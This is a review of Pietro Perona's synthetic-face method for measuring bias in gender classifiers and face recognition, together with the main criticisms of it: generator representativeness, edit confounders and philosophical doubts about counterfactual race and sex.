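# Reception and criticisms of Pietro Perona's synthetic-image approach to bias measurement

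## What did Perona and his co-authors propose, and what did they find?

Face analysis software predicts a person's gender, age or expression from a picture of their face or, in face recognition, whether two pictures show the same person. Researchers call such software biased when it systematically makes more mistakes on some groups of people than on others. Pietro Perona, a computer vision researcher at the California Institute of Technology and Amazon Web Services, has worked with several co-authors to develop a way of measuring bias using computer-generated faces. They edit one attribute of a face at a time, such as skin tone or hair length, keep the others as constant as they can, and check whether the software's error rate changes. They first studied gender classifiers, in 2020, and then face recognition, in 2023.

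Most earlier work relied on observational tests, in which researchers gather real photographs, sort them by group and compare error rates. Perona and his co-authors argue for experimental tests, as in medicine, in which researchers change one attribute and hold the others fixed so that they can identify the cause of a change in the error rate.

### The trouble with the parliament photographs

The observational test that prompted this work was *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). Buolamwini and Gebru assembled the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB), photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. In 2017 they used it to test gender classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and Face++. Error rates were 20.8 to 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women, depending on the company, and at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men.

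These figures show that the classifiers failed one group far more often than another, but not why. Suppose a classifier ignores skin colour and treats short hair as a sign of a man. If most of the dark-skinned women in a set of photographs have short hair and most of the light-skinned women have long hair, the classifier will misclassify many more of the dark-skinned women, and sorting the errors by skin colour will reveal what looks like a skin colour bias. Hair length is then a confounder, a feature that varies with the attribute under study and also affects the error rate. Buolamwini and Gebru recognised the general problem, writing that darker skin alone might not account for the errors, since it may correlate with facial geometry or with ways of presenting gender that were rare in the classifiers' training data.

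Before Perona's team, two groups had edited faces to look for the cause. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) tested IBM's commercial classifier on real photographs from their own approximate copy of PPB. They digitally lightened the skin of the dark-skinned women and left the rest of the face unchanged. The classifier's scores hardly changed, and only 5 or 9 of the 212 women, depending on the recolouring technique, went from misclassified to correctly classified.

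Muthukumar and colleagues next tested whether hair explained the accuracy gap between dark-skinned and light-skinned women. In this copy of PPB, 72 per cent of the dark-skinned women had short hair, against 46 per cent of the light-skinned women. The classifier correctly classified 75 per cent of the short-haired dark-skinned women and 92 per cent of the long-haired ones. But the gap between dark-skinned and light-skinned women remained when the researchers built classifiers that used only faces cropped to exclude hair. They concluded that neither skin nor hair caused the gap and pointed to the lips, eyes and cheeks.

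The cropping experiment is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the results of a classifier that never sees hair are a poor guide to how another classifier uses hair it can see. But the accuracies for the uncropped photographs also suggest that hair length explains only part of the accuracy gap between light-skinned and dark-skinned women. The IBM classifier correctly classified about 90 per cent of short-haired women with light skin and 75 per cent of those with dark skin. These accuracies imply that the gap would have shrunk by roughly four of its fifteen percentage points if the dark-skinned women had worn short hair only as often as the light-skinned women did.

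Muthukumar and colleagues did not edit hair because they knew of no convincing way to change a hairstyle and nothing else. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) used a more flexible tool, the generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a vector, or list of numbers, into an image, and the second network learns to distinguish those images from real ones. Moving through the latent space, the space of all such vectors, changes the face gradually, and some directions correspond roughly to recognisable attributes.

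Denton and colleagues used directions for attributes such as makeup, youth and beards to test a smile classifier, and found that its output sometimes flipped even though the mouth stayed nearly the same. They declined to edit gender, which they regarded as an unstable social construct and not an observable feature of a face. They also warned that attributes remained entangled, so adding makeup, for example, could change the hair.

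### Faces in grids: the 2020 study

In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), with Perona as senior author, kept the GAN and added a great deal of human labelling. They used StyleGAN2, a publicly available model that its developers had trained on Flickr portraits. They generated a face from each of 5,000 random points in its latent space and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate the faces for gender, skin colour, age, hair length, facial hair, makeup, smiling and how fake they looked. Five workers answered each question.

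A generated face doesn't belong to a real person, so it has no true gender or age. The ratings record perceived attributes, meaning what observers report seeing. Balakrishnan and colleagues compare this to people seeing Michelangelo's *David* as a man although the statue is marble.

The team then used the ratings to fit a linear model for each attribute, which predicts the rating from a face's latent vector. Each model defines a flat boundary through latent space, with shorter hair on one side and longer hair on the other, for example, and moving a face perpendicular to that boundary changes its hair length. The directions for different attributes were not at right angles to each other, so at first a move towards shorter hair also made faces look more masculine. The team therefore adjusted each direction to be perpendicular to those of all the other attributes, so that a step along the adjusted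 hair direction does not change the models' predictions for gender, age and the other attributes.

The next step was to build transects, grids of faces in which chosen attributes vary along the axes. Each transect begins at a random point, which the team first moved to a neutral position for all the attributes in the grid. Call that point z and the generator G. Every face in the grid is then

G(z + a·v₁ + b·v₂ + c·v₃)

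where v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the directions for skin colour, hair length and gender, and a, b and c are the sizes of the steps. Each step size took two values, which gives eight faces: pale or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, male or female, in every combination. A thousand transects made 8,000 images.

The workers then labelled these images as well. This second round most distinguishes the method from its precursors, and it matters because the edits do not always come out as intended. In one transect, the generator was supposed to produce a woman but observers saw a man, so the analysis counted that face as a man. The method scores the classifier's answers against the human labels, never against the generator's settings.

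The two rounds produced about 520,000 annotations in about ten hours. At 1.2 cents per annotation, the workers' pay comes to a little over $6,000. The team then discarded images that looked fake or that raters had placed between the categories for gender, skin colour or hair length, leaving 5,713. They also removed children and teenagers, whom PPB does not contain, which left 5,335.

The team tested two classifiers, both copies of ResNet-50, a standard image recognition network. They trained one on CelebA, a large and badly imbalanced set of celebrity photographs, and the other on FairFace, whose makers had tried to correct such imbalances. On an in-house copy of PPB, both made by far the most errors on dark-skinned women, much as the commercial systems had. On the transects, both still made more errors on women than on men, and more on short-haired women than on long-haired women, but Balakrishnan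 and colleagues found no consistent difference between light and dark skin among faces of the same gender and hair length.

They then ran a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each attribute raises or lowers the odds of an error when the other attributes stay the same. Facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age all had significant effects, while skin colour had a negligible one. The regression treats the effect of each attribute as linear and independent of the others, which Balakrishnan and colleagues admit is not true. Age and gender clearly interact, for example, and the CelebA classifier was especially prone to misclassifying small boys as girls. The individual coefficients are therefore rough, but the skin colour result doesn't depend on them because it already appears in the plain comparison of matched groups.

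The disagreement is about why the commercial classifiers performed poorly on dark-skinned women in PPB, not whether they did. The experimental evidence covers only two research models. Balakrishnan and colleagues left out commercial systems because their owners can change them at any time, which makes results hard to reproduce.

There is also some doubt about how much hair length can explain in PPB itself. Balakrishnan and colleagues write that almost no light-skinned women in PPB have short hair, while Muthukumar and colleagues had counted 46 per cent. The two teams labelled the photographs separately and presumably defined "short" differently.

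The two kinds of test lead to different remedies. An engineer with only the PPB results would probably add more pictures of dark-skinned women to the training set. From the transects, Balakrishnan and colleagues conclude that the training set needs more short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, and more children, teenagers and possibly old people. The transects directly support adding short-haired women, but the case for adding long-haired men is weaker, because hair length made almost no difference to errors on men. The authors suspect that the generator hid an effect by giving long-haired men beards.

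### Race and identity: the 2023 study

Editing skin tone leaves the shape of the nose, lips and cheeks mostly unchanged. So race could have a large effect even when skin colour has a negligible one, if the software has trouble with facial features associated with ancestry. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan, 2023) did edit race, but for a different task, face verification, in which a system decides whether two pictures show the same person.

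They used EG3D, a GAN that gives explicit control over the angle of the head. To find the directions for race and gender, they generated 100,000 faces and had a public classifier label them. The 2020 study had avoided using a classifier because its biases would leak into the method, though human raters checked the finished images in this study too. From 1,000 random starting faces, or seeds, the team selected 100 that gave realistic and varied results. They turned each seed into six people, one man and one woman for each of three apparent races (White, Black and East Asian), which made 600 intended identities. For each identity they produced sixteen more images by changing pose, lighting, expression or age, bringing the total to 10,200 images. Later researchers call the dataset CausalFace.

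Liang and colleagues then had people judge whether two synthetic images showed the same person, because synthetic faces, unlike real photographs, have no known identity to check against. Of the 48,000 pairs of images, 12,000 were intended to show the same identity and 36,000 to show different identities of the same race and gender. Nine people rated each pair from "likely same" to "likely different". The team dropped the two highest and two lowest scores, averaged the remaining five, and counted the pair as a match if the average fell below a threshold. Together with the ratings of single images, this took 555,000 annotations.

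Liang and colleagues tested three research models for face verification, two built with a training method called ArcFace and one with an older method called SphereFace. A model's false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that it wrongly rejects, and its false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that it wrongly accepts. A stricter threshold raises the first and lowers the second, so they plotted the two rates against each other for each demographic group.

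All three models had their lowest errors on White faces. The gaps between groups depended on what else had changed between the two pictures. When the head turned, one of the ArcFace models did markedly worse on Black women than on any other group. When age changed, all three models did worst on Black men. When lighting changed, results were fairly even across groups, except that the other ArcFace model did worse on Black and East Asian women. Differences between men and women were less consistent than differences by race.

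So the method does find racial differences, and the 2020 result is not evidence that it misses them. The two studies are compatible, since the task, the generator and the models all changed between them, and a direction that turns a White face into a Black one alters much more than skin tone. Because so many features change together, the 2023 results can't show which of them causes the errors.

### What the authors claim for the method

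In both papers, Perona and his co-authors mainly claim that the test supports causal conclusions. An observational test can show that a system is less accurate on the women in a particular dataset, but they say an experimental test can show that gender affects its accuracy. In the extended version of the 2020 paper, Balakrishnan and colleagues also argue that such measurements hold across populations, because they describe the algorithm and not the people in the test set. The shorter conference version does not list this among the advantages. It is their most ambitious claim, and it holds only if the generated faces cover the populations in question.

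The second advantage is that a generator can supply as many images of a rare group as the investigator wants. PPB, for example, has hardly any long-haired men, so an error rate measured on them is unreliable. This advantage matters most for combinations of attributes, because the number of matching photographs in any collection falls quickly as attributes are added.

A good collection of photographs can take years to assemble, and Balakrishnan and colleagues also hope that synthetic faces will put bias testing within reach of people outside large organisations. The costs in 2020 make that plausible, at least for anyone who already has a suitable generator.

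Finally, the test images don't show real people, which reduces problems of privacy, consent and copyright. The authors call synthetic datasets "free" from such risks in the extended version of the paper, but only "freer" in the conference version. "Freer" is more accurate, because StyleGAN2 was trained on photographs of real people.

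## Do generated faces stand in for real people?

The gender classifier study drew criticism soon after it appeared. In 2020 the technology news site VentureBeat called its method controversial and quoted Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder and technology director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group. O'Sullivan had three objections. Two were about whether anyone should do this kind of work, and the other was about whether the measurements are right. Most of the later evidence concerns the accuracy of the measurements.

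### O'Sullivan's objections

O'Sullivan said that "casually attempting to transform images from one race and gender to another" struck her as "high-tech blackface", and that it was tone-deaf in the year of the Black Lives Matter protests. This is a moral objection to the editing itself, so it can't be answered with error rates. It applies better to the 2023 face recognition study, which did edit race, than to the study she was criticising.

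She also objected that better accuracy on dark faces would serve to "surveil and incarcerate people with darker skin". The 2020 study tested gender classifiers, which don't identify anyone, though the 2023 study did test face recognition. The objection applies equally to *Gender Shades* and any other audit that helps developers fix their products. But evidence of errors can also support a ban. VentureBeat noted that several American cities had banned police use of face recognition, and that companies including Amazon, where all four authors held positions, had halted or ended sales of it.

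O'Sullivan also objected that the generator had learned mainly from White faces. She said that race is more than skin colour and that such a generator will miss other features more common among Black people, so the results may not generalise to real Black people. This could undermine the finding that skin colour had a negligible effect, because darkened faces that kept European features could have hidden a real bias.

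VentureBeat mistakenly reported that the researchers had analysed 5,335 images from the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. Those images were synthetic faces from the transects. A reader of the article would conclude that skin colour made no difference for real parliamentarians, when the finding concerns only generated faces.

### What a generator inherits

Balakrishnan and colleagues conceded part of the objection in their paper. They noticed that StyleGAN2 tended to generate Caucasian-looking faces, and attributed this to its training data, the 70,000 portraits in Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ). They also wrote that they had no tools to determine which faces and combinations of attributes a generator can't produce.

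Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, measured how closely a generator's output follows its training data. They don't discuss Perona's work, but they studied the same portraits and a closely related generator. Mechanical Turk workers who labelled the perceived race of 1,000 random FFHQ portraits saw 69 per cent as White, 4 per cent as Black and 27 per cent as neither. The team then trained generators on three sets of 12,000 faces, which were 20, 50 or 80 per cent Black and the rest White, and had workers label 1,000 images from each generator. Each generator's faces matched the racial mix of its training data, within the margin of error.

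The imbalance grew with truncation, a common technique for improving picture quality. Truncation pulls each latent vector towards the average, so the generator produces fewer unusual faces. At a strong setting, the share of Black faces from the FFHQ generator fell from 4 per cent to zero. Truncation increases the share of whichever group is in the majority, so with a mostly Black training set it raised the share of Black faces.

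Image quality also seemed to differ by race. Maluleke and colleagues showed workers 54,000 pairs of generated faces and asked which face in each pair was more likely to be fake. The workers found White faces more convincing, whatever the racial mix of the training data. But they also preferred the White face in 55.2 per cent of 1,700 comparisons between real photographs of Black and White people. Unbiased judgements of equally good photographs would give 50 per cent. The difference between generated faces may therefore be due, partly or entirely, to bias among the workers or worse original photographs of Black people, rather than to the generators.

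The 2020 study used 5,000 random faces to find its latent directions. If those faces had the same racial mix as FFHQ, only about 200 of them looked Black, so Black faces probably had little influence on the skin colour direction.

Other studies also find that generators mostly reproduce the mix of faces in their training data. Huber, Luu and colleagues, in *Bias and Diversity in Synthetic-based Face Recognition*, used automatic labels to compare three synthetic datasets with the photographs behind them, and found similar distributions of gender, ethnicity, age and head position. There is some evidence that training also adds bias. Grissom, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator*, studied the network that scores how real images look when training StyleGAN3, the successor to StyleGAN2. It gave higher scores to lighter skin,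 to a degree that the training data didn't explain, and among men it gave its lowest scores to Black men with long hair. A generator trained to score well on this network might produce fewer of those faces. But Grissom and colleagues scored photographs and didn't count the faces the generator produced. When Maluleke and colleagues counted generated faces, they found no loss of Black faces without truncation.

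Perona's method can still work despite a shortage of Black faces, because the investigator doesn't rely on random faces. Balakrishnan and colleagues used human ratings to steer their sampling towards particular parts of latent space, until the transects held plenty of dark-skinned faces. They claimed only that this partly corrected the skew, and wrote that an unbiased generator would be better. Steering increases the number of dark-skinned faces but doesn't make them more varied or less like darkened White faces, which was O'Sullivan's point.

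It's hard to know whether this would raise or lower the bias reported in the 2020 study. The study understated the bias if its dark-skinned faces lacked features that confuse classifiers, and overstated it if those faces had more visual flaws than the light-skinned ones. The classifiers made at least as many errors on the transects as on PPB, so the generated faces weren't easy to classify in general, but that comparison can't show whether the dark-skinned faces had the features that confuse classifiers.

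### Newer generators

Perona's teams used GANs. Many newer generators are text-to-image diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce a picture that fits a written prompt. The audits of these models described here don't test Perona's method, but they show whether O'Sullivan's objection would also apply to a newer generator.

Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, generated 56,000 faces with four Western and four Chinese models released between 2023 and 2025. Most of the models produced too many White faces relative to the world's population. Young Black women made up 1.3 per cent of the faces on average, a quarter of what an unbiased generator would produce. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) also reports that Flux-1, a popular diffusion model, overwhelmingly generated White people.

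These audits mostly used prompts that did not specify race, so they again show a shortage of some groups that an investigator could correct by asking for those groups. The evidence on variety within a group is more worrying. In *Limitations of Face Image Generation*, Rosenberg, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) found that prompts naming a demographic group, such as "Indian man", produced people who looked much alike. The researchers had to add personal names to get different-looking individuals.

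Later models haven't clearly improved on this. In *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025) found that skin tones from Stable Diffusion XL varied 19 to 56 per cent less than those in datasets of human faces, and about 30 per cent less than those from earlier versions. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compares three newer models. A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced a diverse range of skin tones, but its faces resembled each other more than those from Imagen 4 or Flux did. This supports O'Sullivan's remark about skin colour, since a wide range of tones can go with a narrow range of faces. White faces were also affected, so the problem isn't limited to minorities.

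Including equal numbers of faces from each group doesn't remove the difficulty either. *SynthFaces* (2026) presents a dataset designed for equal representation, but warns that groups that were rare in a generator's training data may still come out less varied or less faithful. Face recognition models trained on synthetic faces also provide indirect evidence. According to *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), these models usually do worst on African faces, while models trained on photographs do worst on Asian faces. Generation may lose something that matters for recognising African faces in particular, although one synthetic dataset, VariFace, didn't show this pattern.

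### Looking real and being representative

Perona's teams checked whether their faces looked real. In 2020, fewer than 10 per cent of the ratings were "likely fake" or "fake for sure". In 2023, raters judged more than 70 per cent of the images in every demographic group to be likely or surely real. The two figures aren't comparable, because the first is a share of ratings and the second is a share of images, and because in 2023 a human annotator had already removed unrealistic faces.

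Realism matters because visual flaws unrelated to skin colour or gender may cause a classifier to make errors. But realism doesn't show that a set of faces represents a group. A rater looks at one face at a time and so can't tell which faces are missing from the set. A hundred photographs of one Senegalese family would all be rated as real but would be a poor sample of Black people.

Generated faces can even become less varied as they become more realistic. In the experiments by Maluleke and colleagues, workers preferred truncated images to untruncated ones in 58.7 per cent of comparisons. The truncation setting was the same one that had eliminated Black faces.

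Rosenberg and colleagues give a mathematical version of the problem. Suppose a population consists of groups A and B, and A's share is α. In the training data, A's share is β. They model the faces in each group as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, and measure the gap between the generator's distribution and the population's by the largest difference in the probability that the two assign to any set of faces. With enough training images, this gap will very probably still be greater than

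½ · |α − β| · H²(A, B)

where H², the squared Hellinger distance, runs from 0 if the two groups' faces have the same distribution to 1 if they don't overlap at all. More images from the same skewed source therefore can't close the gap. Steering can help, because it lets the investigator reset the shares. But the formula takes for granted that the generator has seen enough of both groups to learn what each looks like, and for a group that makes up 4 per cent of the training data that is the doubtful part.

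Balakrishnan and colleagues removed every face whose average rating for skin colour or gender fell in the middle fifth of the scale. This pruning made the experiment cleaner but the test images even less representative of real people. Many real people have medium skin tones, and observers disagree about the gender of some. Gender classifiers presumably make the most errors on those people, so the error rates on the transects aren't estimates for any real population, even if the comparisons between groups are sound.

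The 2023 study filtered more heavily. The annotator kept 300 of the 1,000 starting faces, based on whether their edited versions looked real and matched the intended race and gender. This probably favoured faces that the annotator found typical of their group. Liang and colleagues then used an algorithm to pick the 100 whose three-dimensional shapes differed most, which preserved variety only among the faces the annotator had kept.

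### Diversity-washing

Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, use the term "diversity-washing" for synthetic data that only superficially answers criticism about who is missing from a dataset. One of them had used a commercial tool from Synthesis AI to build synthetic datasets for testing face recognition. A request for faces of random race produced a set that had equal numbers of men and women and looked diverse at first glance, but most of the faces were White. The tool also lacked variety in its faces of Asian people, Middle Eastern people and Black women.

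Whitney and Norman's other example is Microsoft's FaceSynthetics, a dataset of 100,000 faces derived from 511 scans of real people. Only 30 of the scans were of Black men, and several other groups had fewer. Software can vary the hair, expression and clothing almost without limit, but they argue that this gives "statistical diversity without representational diversity".

Neither example uses Perona's GAN method. Both tools rely heavily on computer graphics, in which designers start from a head shape and add features. StyleGAN2 learned from far more than 511 people, though 4 per cent of FFHQ is only about 2,800 portraits. Perona's teams also had people label the generated images, which would reveal a lack of dark-skinned faces but not a lack of variety among them.

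The 2023 dataset comes closer to the pattern that Whitney and Norman describe. Every Black woman in it shares one of only 100 starting faces with a White woman and an East Asian woman. Liang and colleagues did this to keep the groups matched, but it limits how much the Black women differ from each other to what the starting faces and the edits allow. Closer matching also leaves less room for features that are common in one group and rare in another.

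### Matching real photographs

One way around the problem is to match faces with the generator but test on real photographs. Singh, Balakrishnan and Perona (2021) tried this with 30,000 celebrity photographs in *Matched sample selection with GANs for mitigating attribute confounding*. For each photograph, they searched for a latent vector from which StyleGAN2 would produce a close copy. They then paired photographs of people perceived as women with photographs of people perceived as men that had nearby vectors, and kept only pairs that also scored as similar on a face recognition model. This gave 1,000 photographs, half from each group.

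In the full collection, the men and women differed in race, age and how often they smiled. Matching shrank these differences considerably but didn't balance makeup, probably because hardly any of the men wore it. Singh and colleagues then tested three open-source face recognition models, which should give a small distance between two pictures of the same person. The distances were larger on average for women than for men, and the gap was wider in the matched set than in the full collection, so confounders may have been hiding part of the gender bias.

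The test images are photographs, so a generator can't have left features out of them. But the matching still depends on StyleGAN2 and will ignore any feature that its latent space doesn't capture. The investigator is also limited to the people in the collection and can't generate as many images of a rare group as the test needs.

The same paper has some of the best evidence on what StyleGAN2 can produce. Singh and colleagues selected 30 Black women, 30 Black men, 30 White women and 30 White men, all celebrities. Raters compared a photograph of a celebrity with either another photograph or a StyleGAN2 copy of one. They judged the pair to be the same person 68.3 per cent of the time with real photographs and 66.7 per cent with copies, and differences between the groups were small. So StyleGAN2 can come close to the faces of particular Black people, which counts against the strongest reading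 of O'Sullivan's objection. However, good copies required an expanded latent space, with eighteen vectors per face instead of one. In the ordinary space, which the 2020 study used, copies of celebrities in general were poor likenesses.

Researchers can also run the same models on synthetic faces and on photographs and compare the results. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, using 24 face recognition models, 12 synthetic datasets and 7 collections of photographs. The two best synthetic datasets, MorphFace and Vec2Face, ranked the models much as the photographs did, with an average rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Two datasets designed for testing did worst, at 0.03 and −0.52. Resembling the photographs did not guarantee a similar ranking. CemiFace was closer to them than MorphFace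 or Vec2Face on a standard statistical measure, but its correlation was only 0.65.

Synthetic faces can replace photographs for some purposes, but each dataset needs its own check. The twelve datasets that Borsukiewicz and colleagues examined did not include CausalFace, the dataset from the 2023 study. They also compared models on overall performance, and a dataset that ranks models correctly could still misstate the difference in a model's performance between Black and White faces.

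## Can edited faces and human labels support a causal claim?

Even a set of faces that represents everyone could mislead if the edits change more than the investigator intends. Perona's causal claim depends on edits that change one attribute at a time, or on labels that record any other changes well enough for the investigator to correct for them.

### Keeping the other attributes still

Generators learn from photographs in which attributes are correlated. Women in the training photographs usually have longer hair than men, so moving in the latent-space direction that best predicts long hair also makes a face more feminine. Because of this entanglement, Balakrishnan and colleagues had to adjust their editing directions.

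The adjustment works because their models are linear. The model for an attribute k gives a face with latent vector z the score

n_k · z + b_k

where n_k is the normal, the direction perpendicular to the model's boundary, and b_k is a constant. An edit to another attribute j adds a step a·v_j to z, which changes the score for k by a(n_k · v_j). If v_j is perpendicular to n_k, that product is zero and the score for k stays the same. For each attribute, the team therefore kept only the part of its normal that was perpendicular to the normals of all the others. Shortening the hair then no longer had an obvious effect on gender. The skin colour direction barely needed adjusting, because it was already almost perpendicular to the rest.

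This guarantees that the models' scores stay the same, but other attributes can still change in the image because the models are only approximations. The method also cannot hold constant an attribute that nobody rated, since it has no model of that attribute. The team therefore labelled the finished images and adjusted for the changes that remained.

The simplest estimate of an attribute's effect is the error rate on faces that have it minus the error rate on faces that don't. In a perfectly controlled experiment, this difference estimates the average treatment effect, which is the average change in error when only that attribute changes. For an imperfect experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues propose a regression:

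e_i = β₀ + β₁x_i1 + β₂x_i2 + … + ε_i

Here e_i is the classifier's error on image i, each x is 1 if raters saw the attribute and 0 if they didn't, and ε_i is noise. The coefficient β_j is the change in error associated with attribute j when the other labelled attributes stay the same. The study used the logistic version, in which β_j is a change in the log odds of an error.

The coefficient measures a causal effect only under three conditions:

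- The equation has to fit the real relationship between attributes and errors reasonably well.
- It has to include every relevant attribute, so that there is no hidden confounder.
- It must not include anything that attribute j itself influences, because such a variable would absorb part of j's effect.

Balakrishnan and colleagues write that an experimenter can never be completely sure of having met them.

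Their regression probably violates the last condition for gender because it controls for makeup and beards, which they expected to correlate strongly with gender. If makeup is part of what makes a face look female, the gender coefficient leaves out makeup's contribution. This is less of a problem for the skin colour coefficient, since dark skin doesn't cause makeup or beards.

The pruning also weakened the experiment. The team discarded more than a quarter of the images individually rather than in whole grids, so many of the remaining faces lost some of their matches. Workers tend to find White faces more convincing, so pruning for realism may have removed dark-skinned faces more often. If the classifiers also tended to get the removed faces wrong, the pruning would have hidden some of the effect of skin colour.

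### Beards and earrings

Balakrishnan and colleagues reported two failures of their own method, one of which is that it tends to give long-haired men beards, perhaps because long-haired men in the training photographs tend to have facial hair. A beard presumably makes a man easier to classify, so it could offset any loss of accuracy from long hair. Raters labelled beards, so the regression can in principle separate the two effects, but only if there are enough long-haired men without beards.

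The other failure is more serious because it bears on the main finding. After collecting the labels, the team noticed that turning a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman tended to add earrings. A classifier could use the earrings to identify women, and so do better on dark-skinned women than it otherwise would. Nobody had labelled earrings, so the regression couldn't adjust for them.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a classifier's true error rate is 12 per cent for dark-skinned women and 8 per cent for light-skinned women. Suppose also that earrings cut the error rate by 5 percentage points, and that the generator puts them on 80 per cent of the dark-skinned women and none of the light-skinned ones. The measured error rate for dark-skinned women is then

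12 − 0.8 × 5 = 8 per cent

which is the same as for light-skinned women. The test would find no skin colour bias, although the true gap is four points. If raters had labelled the earrings, the investigator could have compared only the women without them and found the 12 and 8 per cent.

These numbers are invented. Balakrishnan and colleagues don't report how often the earrings appeared or how much they helped the classifiers, so the real effect may have been tiny. They point out that once someone notices such a confounder, the team can label it, adjust for it and remove it from the edits. This is a strength of the method, though it only helps with confounders that people notice. Earrings are easy to see, but classifiers can also react to image flaws that people overlook.

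### Classifier labels and curved paths

In 2023 Liang and colleagues used a classifier's labels to find their race and gender directions. The 2020 team had avoided using such labels because of the risk of bias. If a classifier takes short hair as a sign of a man, for example, a gender direction learned from its labels will also shorten hair. Liang and colleagues also moved along the normals themselves, and do not mention making the directions perpendicular to each other.

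Human raters assessed the 2023 images only for skin tone, gender, expression, age and realism, so the comparison between racial groups can't adjust for hair, makeup or beards. Liang and colleagues concede that their edits can change unintended attributes, especially when several edits are combined. But when they repeated the analysis with the hair removed from the images, they found similar trends, so hair is unlikely to explain the racial gaps.

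Both studies edited faces by moving in straight lines. In 2022 Perona helped to develop an alternative that follows curves. Balakrishnan, Gadde and colleagues (2022), in *Rayleigh EigenDirections (REDs)*, start from a single face and measure how small steps in latent space affect two sets of features, those they want to vary and those they want to keep. They then look for the step δ that

maximises ‖J_c δ‖² while keeping ‖J_f δ‖² close to 0

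where the matrices J_c and J_f contain the rates of change of the varying and the fixed features. After each short step they calculate the best direction again, so the path bends. The method can hold fixed a feature that no single scale captures, such as identity, which they represented by 512 numbers from a face recognition model. In a test on 50 random faces, the curved paths preserved identity better than straight ones and changed the hair or the shape of the face just as much.

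Among simpler attributes, the new method did about as well as the old one on age, head position and smiling, and failed more often on gender. Most faces look clearly male or clearly female, so a small step rarely changes the apparent gender and gives the method little to guide its next step. Dark-skinned starting faces also produced less varied results than light-skinned ones. Using a face recognition model to hold identity fixed may introduce the bias that a test of face recognition is supposed to measure. Curved paths wouldn't have solved the earring problem either, because the method holds fixed only the features that the investigator lists.

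### Should the other attributes stay still?

Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020) argue in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* that changing one attribute and nothing else can be the wrong aim, because some attributes cause others. Making a face older, for example, should also make grey hair more likely. They criticise Denton and colleagues, among others, for ignoring such links. They don't address Perona's work, but the point applies to it because it also aims to change one attribute alone.

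In Dash and colleagues' own method, the investigator first draws a graph of which attributes cause which. The software then changes the chosen attribute, updates everything that depends on it and generates the picture. They used this to test a classifier that labels celebrities as attractive or not. Giving people black hair changed the label in 10 per cent of cases, and 59 per cent of those changes were from unattractive to attractive. Giving them pale skin as well raised these figures to 18 per cent and 94 per cent. So tests with edited faces can detect skin colour bias, at least in a strongly biased classifier.

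An edit that ages a face but leaves the hair brown measures the effect of age apart from hair colour, while an edit that also turns the hair grey measures the effect of ageing as a whole. The narrower effect is more useful to an engineer deciding which pictures to add to the training set, but the broader one is closer to what happens to real people. Measuring the broader effect also depends on the investigator's graph being right, and Dash and colleagues weren't confident enough to draw one for gender.

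### Can race or sex change alone?

Some philosophers and legal scholars doubt that anyone can change race or sex by itself, even in principle. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, discuss a 1970s case in which the University of California, Berkeley's graduate school admitted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants. The gap vanished within departments, because women had applied more often to the competitive ones. A standard causal model treats sex as a trait that influences both the choice of department and the admission decision. It also assumes modularity, meaning that one of these links could change without disturbing the others.

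Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status, so there is no "sex-on-its-own" to vary. Their paper appeared shortly before Perona's and doesn't discuss it, but the argument also applies to faces. Long hair, makeup and a smooth chin help make a face look female, so if an edit holds them fixed, it isn't obvious that what it changes is gender.

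Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) make a similar argument about race in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, also without referring to Perona. If race is a social position created by history and power, changing one person's features doesn't change their race. They think asking what would happen if only a person's race were different probably makes sense only if race is a set of physical traits, a view they consider outdated.

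The natural reply is that Perona's method changes how a face looks and doesn't claim to change anyone's race or sex. The labels record what observers perceive. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, had already proposed studying perceptions of race and sex instead of the traits themselves. In a famous experiment of this kind, cited by Balakrishnan and colleagues, researchers sent employers similar CVs under stereotypically Black or White names and counted the replies.

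Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, defends such experiments on the slightly different grounds that the experimenter changes a signal of race, here a name, and so doesn't need to settle what race is. But Weinberger adds that causal analysis alone can't determine what counts as a signal of race, because that also depends on facts about society and views about what discrimination is.

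The critics don't accept the appeal to perception. Kasirzadeh and Smart object that people don't agree on what they perceive when they perceive race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024) that perceiving someone's race often involves perceiving other things about them. A prosecutor who sees a defendant as Black may also form beliefs about the defendant's income or criminal record, and an experiment can't remove those beliefs.

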